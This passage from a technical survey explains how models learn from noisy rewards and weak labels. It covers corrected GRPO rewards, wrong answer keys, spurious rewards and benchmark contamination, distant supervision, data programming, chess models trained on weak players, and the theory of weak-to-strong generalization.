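With ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = 0.1, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.8 and a rejected one gets −0.2. The errors cancel on average, as they do with the corrected loss for labels, so correct responses get an average reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0.

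In GRPO, however, correcting the rewards before normalisation has no effect. The correction only shifts and rescales them, and subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes both changes. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards directly in the update, in place of the normalised advantage.

The forward correction needs only ρ₊. It gives accepted responses a weight of ρ₊ and rejected ones a weight of ρ₊ − 1, or 0.4 and −0.6 in the example. The average weight of a correct response is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, and that of a wrong response is 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.5, which is −J. Training therefore makes wrong responses less likely, and correct responses become more likely because probabilities add up to one. Cai and colleagues estimate ρ₊ during training by sending a random sample of the rejected responses to a small language model and counting how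 many it labels correct.

The two weights differ by 1, just as the ordinary rewards do. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the average update, so the average update under the forward correction points in the same direction as under the uncorrected noisy reward. If errors are random, this is also the direction of the average update under the true reward, though the noisy update is shorter by a factor of J. The average direction is then already correct, so the corrections can only change the size and variability of the steps. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the method as effectively a change in learning rate.

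Correcting for the noise can still help when training time is limited. When Cai and colleagues used artificial noise, their corrected models performed almost as well as models trained on clean rewards across several maths benchmarks. With real checkers, Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points over the plain rule-based reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar correction to agents that operate a computer, where a vision model evaluates whether the agent has completed its task.

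### How much noise training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. They reversed all test results for a whole group of responses with a given probability (the noise rate), drawing the noise anew each time a problem came up. They always evaluated the model with the correct tests. The score, roughly the share of tests passed, was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within one point of that at noise rates up to 20%, and fell by 1.4 points at 25%, 2.0 points at 30% and much more at 40%. These estimates are uncertain because there were only 90 evaluation problems and three to six runs per setting. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

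Reversing the results of a whole group is a mild form of noise. It flips the sign of every advantage but leaves the sizes unchanged, so at a 30% noise rate the average update is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the clean one. Reversing the results of individual responses mixes up their order within the group. At a 10% noise rate, this lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups lowered it to 0.891. The noise did not affect the reward's penalty for responses without a proper code block, so some of the improvement may reflect better formatting.

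Results varied more when language models replaced the tests as checkers. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model, each from a single run.

In 2025, Lv and colleagues had reported even greater tolerance of noise in mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi's figures, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, and reached 75.9% without noise. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions.

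Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach the opposite conclusion. They studied wrong answer keys, which cause the same error every time the question comes up. They started with a dataset that Shao and colleagues had built in 2025 from wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In a random sample of 20 of these answers, Zhu and Kang found that eight were in fact correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had not recognised an equivalent form. They then screened the whole set with language models and manual checks, removed 16.4% of it, and kept 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

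Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on these keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on clean keys. It scored 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from two American mathematics competitions, AIME and AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box, and when given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. The loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were.

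Zhu and Kang then studied natural errors in Text2SQL, the task of translating questions into database queries. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset, and found that 372 needed correction. Five models were each 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. The test set was also corrected, so errors in it can't explain the difference.

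Zhu and Kang tried five improved training algorithms with half the maths answer keys wrong, and all of them stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean keys. One of the five was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which Zhu and Kang supplied with the true noise rates.

### Spurious rewards

The dataset that Zhu and Kang cleaned came from a study in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of its answers. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers also helped. A random reward has a J of zero, so by Rad and colleagues' equation the model should not have improved.

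Gupta and Joshi report that the effect was much weaker elsewhere. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and even the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems. Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping. Random advantages average to zero, but clipping cuts off some updates and not others, and the remaining updates can strengthen habits the model already has. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in code, which tends to help it with mathematics.

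*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that the model had seen the test problems before. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. Random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on the ten-step problems in the paper's newly generated arithmetic set, which the model cannot have memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that when affected models were trained with spurious rewards, the answers became more predictable to them while the text of the questions became less so. This pattern fits recall of stored answers better than improved reasoning.

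*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that memorisation is the full explanation. It notes that researchers have found contamination only in test sets such as MATH-500, and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Gupta and Joshi note that some models outside the Qwen family also improved, and regard the cause as unsettled. The less controversial, practical lesson is that a higher score on an old benchmark may mean that the model has become better at returning a known answer, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) puts it, without getting better at new problems. This affects much of the field, since 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a model from the Qwen family.

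Zhu and Kang attribute Shao and colleagues' result from rewarding wrong answers to correct keys left in the data, but this probably explains only part of it. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the loss relative to clean training grew by about 0.9 points for every additional 10% of wrong keys, so having 16% of the keys correct should reduce the loss by about 1.5 points. Shao and colleagues' model came within 5 points of clean training, whereas the loss was 9 points once the correct keys were removed.

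### Wrong keys and the average J

Rad and colleagues' equation may reconcile the two sides, though this is an inference that nobody has tested directly. The equation applies to one question at a time. When Plesner and colleagues reverse 30% of groups at random, J is 0.4 on every question because each question gets new noise whenever it returns, whereas a wrong answer key is wrong every time its question returns.

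Suppose half the keys in a dataset are wrong. On every question, the model gives the correct answer 50% of the time, one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, and other wrong answers 30% of the time. Each wrong key matches that particular wrong answer. When the key is right, J is 1. When it is wrong, the checker rejects every correct response and accepts 20 out of every 50 wrong ones, so J is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. The average J over the dataset is (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3, the same as for random flips at a rate of 35%.

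Applied to each question separately, the equation predicts that the model learns the correct answer to half of them and the wrong key to the other half, and that longer training only makes it more consistent. This average alone would instead suggest slow progress towards correct answers on all questions. The average also falls towards zero during training, because as the model settles on the wrong keys, more of its wrong responses match them and J on those questions approaches −1.

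This would explain why the forward correction failed even with the true noise rates. It treats all questions alike, so it can't reverse the direction of learning on only those with a wrong key. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) adds that estimating flip rates between labels doesn't suit this setting, because wrong answers don't form a fixed set of classes. It also matters that Zhu and Kang's keys were the model's own mistakes, which it reproduced easily, earning rewards 149% higher than on clean data.

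The inference fits less well with the size of the losses. With half the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang's models lost a few points on new problems, far less than half their accuracy. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, J was −1 wherever the rewards were reversed, and the model still lost less than four points. The equation does not account for the fact that a model applies what it learns from one question to others. Correct keys all reward sound mathematics, while wrong keys reward many different mistakes, whose effects may partly cancel out. A negative J on some questions may therefore seriously harm performance on new ones only if the mistakes have something in common.

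Random keys are another poor fit. Zhu and Kang also trained on random whole numbers as keys, which a model rarely matches, so J should be close to zero and accuracy should change little, but it fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Normalisation may be partly responsible, because a single chance match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.9. A direct test of the inference would compare two training runs with the same share of wrong keys, fixed in one and redrawn on every pass in the other.

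## Rules, databases and several weak sources

A mistake in an answer key affects only one question, but a database or hand-written rule can repeat a mistake across thousands of different examples because it labels them all by the same procedure. This can happen in distant supervision, the method Mintz and colleagues used to label text from a database.

### From a database fact to a labelled sentence

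The method starts with a fact from Freebase, for instance that Virginia contains Richmond. A program that recognises names searches a large body of text for sentences that mention both places, such as "Richmond, the capital of Virginia". From each sentence, the method extracts features, mainly the words between and around the two names and the grammatical path that connects them. It then merges the features from all sentences about the pair into one list and labels it "contains".

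Merging evidence from several sentences helps when each one is ambiguous. A sentence that calls *Saving Private Ryan* Steven Spielberg's film could mean that he wrote, produced or directed it. Another may show that he directed it but not that it is a film. Together they show that he directed the film. For negative examples, the program randomly picks pairs of names that Freebase lists under no relation.

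A classifier then learns how strongly each feature indicates each relation. If it is later given "Vienna, the capital of Austria", it predicts that Austria contains Vienna because the wording matches that of the Richmond sentence.

The 1.8 million facts from the database covered 940,000 people, places and other entities, while the hand-labelled collections of the time contained about 17,000 examples. Mintz and colleagues trained on 800,000 Wikipedia articles and tested on another 400,000. They report extracting 10,000 new facts with a precision (the share of extracted facts that are correct) of 67.6%. Paid workers judged samples from the ten most frequent relations. Among the 1,000 top-ranked predictions for each relation, precision was 91% for birthplaces but 46% for film directors and 42% for county seats.

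Some wrong training labels do little harm. The method labels "Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France" as stating that France contains Nantes, but few other sentences share that wording, so the classifier learns little from it. Wrong labels do more harm when the wording recurs. *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text* (Riedel, Yao and McCallum, 2010) gives an example from the *New York Times*, "Roger McNamee, a managing director at Elevation Partners". McNamee founded the firm, so the method labels this sentence as stating that he did. Many founders are also directors of their companies, so the classifier learns to treat "managing director at" as evidence of founding and then labels people who only work for a company as its founders. This error is systematic because it depends on the wording of the sentence, so more newspaper text of the same kind would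 strengthen the association.

To see how often this happens, Riedel and colleagues checked 100 matched sentences for each of three relations in two collections of text. In the *New York Times*, the matched sentence did not state the relation in 38% of cases for nationality, 35% for birthplace and 20% for one place containing another, an average of 31%. In Wikipedia the figures were 20%, 20% and 10%, an average of about 17% (the article gives 13%). Much of Freebase came from Wikipedia, whose articles tend to state basic facts about their subjects. Newspapers often mention people together with their country without saying that they are citizens.

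### At least one sentence

Riedel and colleagues relaxed the assumption that every matched sentence states the relation, and assumed only that at least one does. Their model has a variable for the relation between two names and a separate yes/no variable for whether each sentence that mentions both names states that relation. If Freebase lists the pair under a relation, training favours solutions with at least one "yes" among these sentences. If Freebase doesn't list the pair, every "yes" counts against the solution. Another article in the collection states that McNamee founded Elevation Partners. That sentence alone meets the requirement, so the "managing director" sentence can be a "no", and its wording need not count as evidence of founding.

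Two annotators judged the 1,000 top-ranked predictions from the *New York Times*. Precision was 87% with the original assumption and 91% with the weaker one, which means almost a third fewer errors. Among the top 100 predicted founders, precision rose from 45% to 72%. A third model, which also treated each sentence separately but kept the original assumption, did worse than the simple classifier. The improvement therefore came from the weaker assumption and not from the more elaborate model.

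The weaker assumption makes no difference to a pair that appears in only one sentence. If a "director of" sentence is the only one that mentions a founder and the company, the model must still treat it as stating that the person founded the company. The assumption helps more when a pair appears in more sentences. If each sentence independently had a 31% chance of not stating the relation, the assumption would be false for 31% of pairs with one sentence, 10% with two and 3% with three. In practice it probably fails more often, since a newspaper can mention a person and a country many times without stating the person's nationality.

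Multiple-instance learning, or learning from groups in which at least one member is positive, is one of the eleven settings in the framework of Chen and colleagues. In *FastBUS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also treat it as one case of the general problem of inferring hidden labels from weak ones, and report that their method runs up to 480 times faster than other general methods.

Databases also have gaps. If a sentence states someone's birthplace and Freebase lacks it, the sentence may become a negative example. Mintz and colleagues expected such cases to have little effect on training, but the gaps clearly affect testing. Riedel and colleagues found that precision was much higher when people judged the predictions than when a program compared them with held-out Freebase facts. Many of the supposed mistakes were true facts missing from the database. In *Modeling Missing Data in Distant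 Supervision for Information Extraction*, Ritter, Zettlemoyer and colleagues therefore model missing entries as unknowns instead of assuming that a fact absent from the database is also absent from the text.

### Labelling functions

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) lets users combine several sources of labels, rather than rely on a single database, by writing short programs called labelling functions. Each function looks at an example and votes yes, votes no or abstains. Suppose the task is to decide whether a sentence states that a gene causes a disease. One function can look up the gene and disease in a database, which labels few sentences but does so fairly accurately. Another can apply a rule of thumb to the wording, which labels many more sentences less accurately.

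The votes sometimes conflict. Developers used to handle this by putting the rules in a fixed order and using the first vote, and tuning such a system often took weeks or longer. Data programming instead estimates each function's accuracy and computes the probability of each label from the votes. The student trains on these probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 84%, the student's loss on that example is 0.84 times the loss for "yes" plus 0.16 times the loss for "no".

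The difficult step is estimating the accuracies without any correct labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) had addressed the same problem in medical records, where several observers may record a patient's answer differently and the true answer is unknown. The algorithm can start from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It calculates how often each observer disagrees with that guess, then recalculates how likely each possible answer is to be true, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

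### Inferring accuracy from agreement

A simple case shows why this is possible. Suppose three sources label every example yes or no, the two classes are equally common, and the sources are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whichever class is true. Their errors are independent. Now code each "yes" as +1 and each "no" as −1, and let aᵢ be the accuracy of source i. The product of two votes is +1 when the sources agree and −1 when they disagree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the average product is

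aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ) − aᵢ(1 − aⱼ) − (1 − aᵢ)aⱼ = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1).

For such a source, the quantity cᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1 equals its informativeness J. The three sources have c₁ = 0.8, c₂ = 0.6 and c₃ = 0.4. We can't observe these values directly, but we can count how often two sources agree.

| Pair | Agreement | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 74% | 0.48 |
| 90% and 70% | 66% | 0.32 |
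| 80% and 70% | 62% | 0.24 |

The first two products both contain c₁. Multiplying them and dividing by the third cancels the other two unknowns:

c₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64.

So c₁ is 0.8 and the first source is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives c₂² = 0.36 and c₃² = 0.16, so the second and third sources are right 80% and 70% of the time. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses methods based on such triplets of sources to speed up weak supervision.

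The calculation needs at least three sources, since two give only one equation for two unknowns. It also needs some reason to believe that the sources are mostly better than chance, because sources with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often as sources with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. It works poorly with very weak sources. If all three were right 55% of the time, each average product would be 0.01. With 10,000 examples the standard error would also be about 0.01, so the estimated accuracies could easily be far off.

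Once the accuracies are known, they give the probability that the majority is right for each pattern of votes.

| Dissenting source | Share of examples | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 98.8% |
| The 70% source | 23% | 93.9% |
| The 80% source | 15% | 84.0% |
| The 90% source | 11% | 50.9% |

Overall, the majority vote is right 90.2% of the time, hardly better than the best source alone. Combining the sources helps mainly by showing which labels to trust. When the best source disagrees with the other two, the resulting label is about as likely to be wrong as right, and a student trained on the probabilities learns almost nothing from it. A student trained on plain majority votes would give it the same weight as any other label.

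### Sources that share their errors

With three independent sources that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

With five such sources, the majority would be right 94.2% of the time. But if the three sources always give the same answer, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and adding more copies does not improve its accuracy.

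Shared errors also distort the estimated accuracies. Suppose one source is right 90% of the time and the other two are identical and right 70% of the time. The copies always agree, so their average product is 1, and each has an average product of 0.32 with the better source. For a copy, the triplet calculation gives c² = (1 × 0.32) / 0.32 = 1, an accuracy of 100%. For the better source it gives c² = (0.32 × 0.32) / 1, so c is 0.32 and the estimated accuracy is 66%. A label model built on these estimates would follow the copies every time, so its labels would be only 70% accurate. Collecting more examples would not correct the estimates.

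Adding a fourth source can reveal some dependence between the sources' errors. Each source then belongs to three triplets, and if the errors are independent, all three should give about the same estimate of its accuracy. Large differences suggest that some sources share errors. This check can miss an error that all the sources share, since they may then agree just as independent, accurate sources would.

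Ratner and colleagues let users declare dependencies, for example that two functions are near-duplicates or that one exists to correct another. The system then estimates the strength of each dependency. On a task of finding diseases in text, declaring dependencies raised the F1 score by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of true cases that the classifier finds. The method relies on users to notice the dependencies, so a misconception shared by the people who write the rules would be harder to declare.

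### What data programming gained

Ratner and colleagues compared data programming with the older method of taking the label from the first rule that votes. They tested both on three relation-extraction tasks, once with hand-designed features and once with features learned by a neural network. Data programming did better in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.9 F1 points. They report an average gain of 2.34 points.

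It is less clear how much of this came from comparing votes, because the gains were largest where the functions overlapped least. In a task on links between genetic mutations and physical traits, 27% of the examples received more than one vote, and the gains were only 1.6 and 0.5 points. In a task on interactions between genes, only 0.35% of the examples received more than one vote, yet the gains were 3.6 and 4.9 points. The votes on those few examples also conflicted about nine times out of ten. Two independent functions that are usually right should agree more often than not, so the simple model above can't describe these functions well. One possible reason is that some of them only ever voted yes and others only no. Inferring accuracy from agreement probably explains only a small part of the gains on this task.

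The paper also proves that, with enough labelling functions that meet certain conditions, the student's error shrinks with the number of unlabelled examples about as fast as it would with the number of correctly labelled ones. This is useful because unlabelled text is cheap. But the proof assumes that once the votes are known, the example's other features carry no further information about the true label. If that held exactly, the student could never be more accurate than the best guess from the votes. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a student that corrects its teacher, because such a student has to use features that the labelling functions ignore.

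In an early trial, a handful of bioinformatics researchers spent under eight hours writing labelling functions, with no labelled training set. The resulting classifier came within 10 F1 points of one trained on correct labels. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the method into a general system. In its user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster than by labelling examples by hand, and their models performed on average 45.5% better than models trained on seven hours of hand labelling. In tests on applications and public datasets, the system came within an average of 3.6% of the performance achieved with large hand-labelled training sets. For many projects, a loss that small is acceptable if it avoids months of labelling.

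### Imitating many imperfect players

Data programming records which source produced each vote. A language model trained on text by many people usually has no such record, but it can still combine their knowledge. Zhang and colleagues used chess experiments to show how it does this.

A model trained to predict the moves of many players learns the average of their behaviour. If a third of them would play a certain move in some position, the model gives that move a probability of one third. A model that samples its moves from these probabilities can't beat the best player, because its expected score is the average of the players' scores. At a temperature near zero, the model instead always plays the most probable move, which is in effect the winner of a vote among the players.

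The best move doesn't need a majority to be the most probable. Suppose three players each know the best move in a different third of all positions, and elsewhere pick at random from ten moves. Each player finds the best move 40% of the time. In any position, one player knows the best move and the other two guess, so the average probability they give it is (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4. Each of the other nine moves has a probability of about 0.07. A student that samples from these probabilities is right 40% of the time, like its teachers, while a student that always takes the most probable move is right every time. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

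However, if the two players who don't know the position both choose the same tempting but wrong move, that move has a probability of two thirds, and the low-temperature student always plays it. If this happens in every position, the student is worse than any of the three players.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on human games from Lichess, a free chess site with about a billion games in the period they used. The models were trained on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each had 50 million parameters and learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To measure the models' strength, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels of difficulty.

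The models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached their ratings of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, they did not surpass the players they were trained on. In the same positions, lowering the 1000 model's temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of only 2.15 percentage points, though in some positions the gain was more than 5 points. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. One would expect this pattern if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose games through occasional blunders, and if different players blunder differently.

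Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to surpass them because those players' games lack the diversity that voting needs. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who does so. To test this, they measured how much players' moves varied in the same position. As this explanation predicts, moves varied most among players rated up to 1000 and least among those rated up to 1500.

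The evidence is suggestive but thin, because it rests on three datasets and the researchers could measure variety only in positions that occur often, which excludes most of the middle of the game. The two successful models both stopped near 1500, so a limit on how well a small model can play without seeing the board could also explain the failure. An artificial experiment supports the role of diversity more directly. Five simulated experts labelled data with different random distortions of the correct rule, and the student outperformed the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

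Voting can only select moves that some of the players already make. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the effect as removing errors, and say it is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

### Language models as annotators

Labelling functions save people from labelling examples one by one, but people still have to write the functions. *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (2023) describes this task as laborious and understudied. Earlier systems tried to reduce the work by generating functions from a small labelled dataset or by proposing functions for a user to check.

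Language models can now do much of this work. They can label examples directly, with few or no correctly labelled examples to learn from. Lang wrote in 2025 that their use as "synthetic annotators" had accelerated the move towards weak supervision. They can also help to write the rules. *DALL* (2026) lets users and language models define labelling functions by filling in a structured specification instead of writing code. To correct noisy labels, it combines this with active learning, in which the system selects particular examples for closer attention.

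These tools make it easy to add votes, but how much a vote helps still depends on whether its errors are independent of the others. A developer could ask one language model the same question in ten wordings and count ten votes. If the model misunderstands the task, most of those votes may be wrong on the same examples. The agreement calculation would then overestimate their accuracy, as it did for the two copies of the 70% source, and a more accurate human annotator who disagreed with them would look unreliable.

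## Which of the teacher's errors the student inherits

Ten votes from one language model can share a mistake, and counting the votes won't remove it. The student may still not learn the mistake, because a model can only learn mistakes it can express. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact formula for which errors the student inherits when it minimises the squared loss, the average squared difference between prediction and label.

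### What the student can express

Suppose a student learns to estimate the rents of flats from their size alone, using a teacher's estimates as labels. If the teacher sets rents too high for large flats and too low for small ones, the student learns this mistake by making rent rise too steeply with size. If the teacher instead sets rents too high at even house numbers and equally too low at odd ones, the mistakes cancel among flats of the same size and don't change the student's estimates.

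To make this exact, split the target f and the teacher's error e into a part that the student can express ("in") and a part that it can't ("out"):

f = f_in + f_out, e = e_in + e_out.

The "in" part is the closest approximation within the student's reach, and the "out" part is uncorrelated with everything the student can express. The split requires that the student can also express any weighted sum of functions it can express, as a linear model can. With unlimited data, the student learns the closest available approximation to the teacher's signal f + e, which is f_in + e_in. Its own error is then

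(f_in + e_in) − f = e_in − f_out.

The two terms are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up. Write ‖·‖² for the mean square over all examples, and "risk" for the expected squared error measured against the target:

student's risk = ‖f_out‖² + ‖e_in‖²

teacher's risk = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

improvement = ‖e_out‖² − ‖f_out‖².

The student inherits the part of the teacher's error that it does not filter out, e_in. It is more accurate than the teacher if the error it filters out is larger than the part of the target it fails to learn.

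Li and Cai give an example in which the teacher's risk is 5 and the student's would be 2 even with correct labels. If the student filters out 4 of the teacher's 5, it inherits 1, and its risk is 2 + 1 = 3. If it filters out only 1, it inherits 4, and its risk is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher than the teacher's. The performance gap recovered, measured in risk, is (5 − 3)/(5 − 2) = 0.67 in the first case and −0.33 in the second.

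Random errors that average to zero for every kind of example are uncorrelated with any function of the features, so a student with enough data filters them out completely. Flipped yes/no labels usually don't average to zero, so they shift the student's predictions, but adjusting the cut-off between yes and no can correct this.

Extra features help the student express more of the target, but also more of the teacher's error. For example, a student can learn the wolf-blind teacher's rule only if it can tell wolves from dogs, and then it learns the rule perfectly. This fits the small gains in Burns and colleagues' test with science questions. On this account, a strong student is one whose features suit the target better than they suit the teacher's mistakes.

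### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

If the student can express the whole target, f_out is zero and the improvement equals ‖e_out‖². In that case e_out is also the difference between the teacher's labels and the student's predictions, so the improvement equals the student's squared error in fitting those labels.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this mean squared disagreement the misfit. They prove a more general version:

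student's risk ≤ teacher's risk − misfit.

If the set of functions available to the student contains the target and is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, then the squared distance from teacher to target is at least the squared distance from student to teacher plus the squared distance from student to target. The student is the point in the set closest to the teacher. If the angle at the student between the lines to the teacher and the target were less than 90 degrees, a small step towards the target would bring the student closer to the teacher. Convexity keeps that step inside the set, so the student would not have been the closest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, which gives the inequality, with equality at 90 degrees by Pythagoras' theorem. The proof needs no assumption about how the teacher went wrong.

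The result is useful because measuring the misfit requires no correct labels. In experiments on artificial and real data, the improvement matched the misfit closely. To choose between several weak teachers, Charikar and colleagues suggest keeping the student for which the teacher's risk minus the misfit is smallest. Estimating each teacher's risk requires some trusted labels.

Misfit is misleading if the student can't express the target. If the teacher had a risk of 0, a student with ‖f_out‖² = 2 would have a misfit of 2 but would be worse than the teacher. In Li and Cai's example, if f_out and e_out are uncorrelated, the misfit is 6 where the student improves by 2, and 3 where it gets worse by 1. Charikar and colleagues allow for this with an error term that grows with the square root of the student's best achievable risk. Their bound for limited data adds terms that shrink only with the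 fourth root of the number of pseudo-labels, so making them ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels.

Developers usually train language models with cross-entropy, not squared loss. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to the Bregman divergences, a family of losses that covers cross-entropy. The paper also addresses convexity, which most neural networks lack because averaging the outputs of two networks generally gives a function that no single network of that size computes. If the student is instead a weighted average of k strong models, the relation holds up to an error that vanishes as k grows, though developers normally train only one model (k = 1).

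The choice of loss can also affect what the student inherits. *On the Emergence of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends the reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of teacher and student. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it s. The ordinary loss, −0.6 log s − 0.4 log(1 − s), is lowest at s = 0.6, so the student learns the teacher's uncertainty. The reverse loss, −s log 0.6 − (1 − s) log 0.4, falls steadily as s rises to 1. This pushes the student toward certainty in the teacher's more probable answer, though the push is weaker when the teacher is less certain. In the paper's experiments, adding this loss consistently improved the student. It suits an underconfident teacher, but if the teacher slightly favors the wrong answer, the student becomes certain of that answer.

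### Why accuracy does not determine a teacher's value

The student's risk depends on the teacher only through e_in, while the teacher's accuracy depends on both e_in and e_out. If the student's best achievable risk is 2, a teacher with a risk of 5 can produce a student with any risk between 2 and 7. Li and Cai prove that the student's risk remains similarly undetermined even when the sizes of several teachers' errors and all the correlations between them are known.

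This matters most when developers combine teachers. Data programming weights its sources to make the combined labels more accurate, which is a different goal from making the student more accurate. Suppose the student inherits all of Teacher A's risk of 3 but only 0.5 of Teacher B's risk of 10. The teachers' errors are uncorrelated, and the student's best achievable risk is again 2.

| Training labels | Risk of the labels | Inherited error | Student's risk |
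|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A alone | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Teacher B alone | 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 77% A, 23% B (most accurate labels) | 2.3 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 14% A, 86% B (best for the student) | 7.4 | 0.43 | 2.43 |

The most accurate mixture leads to a worse student than the less accurate teacher alone. Li and Cai show that choosing the most accurate mixture can make the inherited error arbitrarily many times larger than the best achievable. The absolute increase is limited, because with positive weights the inherited error can't exceed that of the worst teacher. Finding the best mixture requires knowing e_in, which depends on the unknown target and generally can't be determined from unlabelled data.

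### Errors that the student could express

A large neural network can represent almost any function, including one that makes its teacher's mistakes, so by the formula above it should inherit nearly all of them. It can inherit fewer if it doesn't learn to reproduce all of the teacher's labels.

Consider one component of a prediction whose correct value is 10. The teacher's values average 10 but have a variance of 25, so its expected squared error is 25. If the student keeps only a share t of the teacher's value, its expected squared error is

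25t² + 100(1 − t)².

The first term is the teacher's remaining noise, and the second is a bias that the student introduces by shrinking the value. With t = 0.8, the total is 16 + 4 = 20, less than the teacher's 25. But if the teacher has already shrunk its values by a fifth, its error is already 20, and a student that shrinks them by another fifth raises the total to about 23.

Ridge regression shrinks in this way. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the model's squared coefficients, and it keeps a share of roughly v/(v + λ) of each component, where v is the component's variance in the data and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a component with a variance of 4 keeps 80% of its value and one with a variance of 0.1 keeps 9%. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that a student with a suitable penalty can compensate for a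 teacher whose penalty was too weak. It also shows that a student can outperform its teacher by using a penalty better suited to the target, for example one that mainly shrinks components that have little to do with the task.

Shrinkage can also make wrong labels better than right ones. A student that keeps 80% of every value turns a correct 10 into 8, but a teacher's 12.5 into 10. Li and Cai show that such interactions between the teacher's error and the student's own bias can be ruled out in general only if the student learns the closest approximation available to it, as in the example with the flats.

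### Stopping early, and the quadratic limit

A student can also keep less of the teacher's signal by training for a shorter time. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study networks with a fixed random first layer, so training adjusts only the output weights. The student has no pre-training, but having more neurons than the teacher is enough for it to do better.

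Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, work out the details for the same kind of network. The teacher trains optimally on unlimited correct data, so its only weakness is its limited number of neurons. The student has infinitely many neurons, starts from zero and trains on the teacher's predictions. After time t, it has learned a share

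1 − e^(−ψt)

of each component of the teacher's signal, where ψ measures how strongly the student's features respond to that component. At t = 3, it has learned 95% of a component with ψ = 1 but only 3% of one with ψ = 0.01. If simple patterns have a large ψ and much of the teacher's error lies in complicated ones, stopping at the right time separates them. With unlimited time, the student becomes an exact copy of its teacher.

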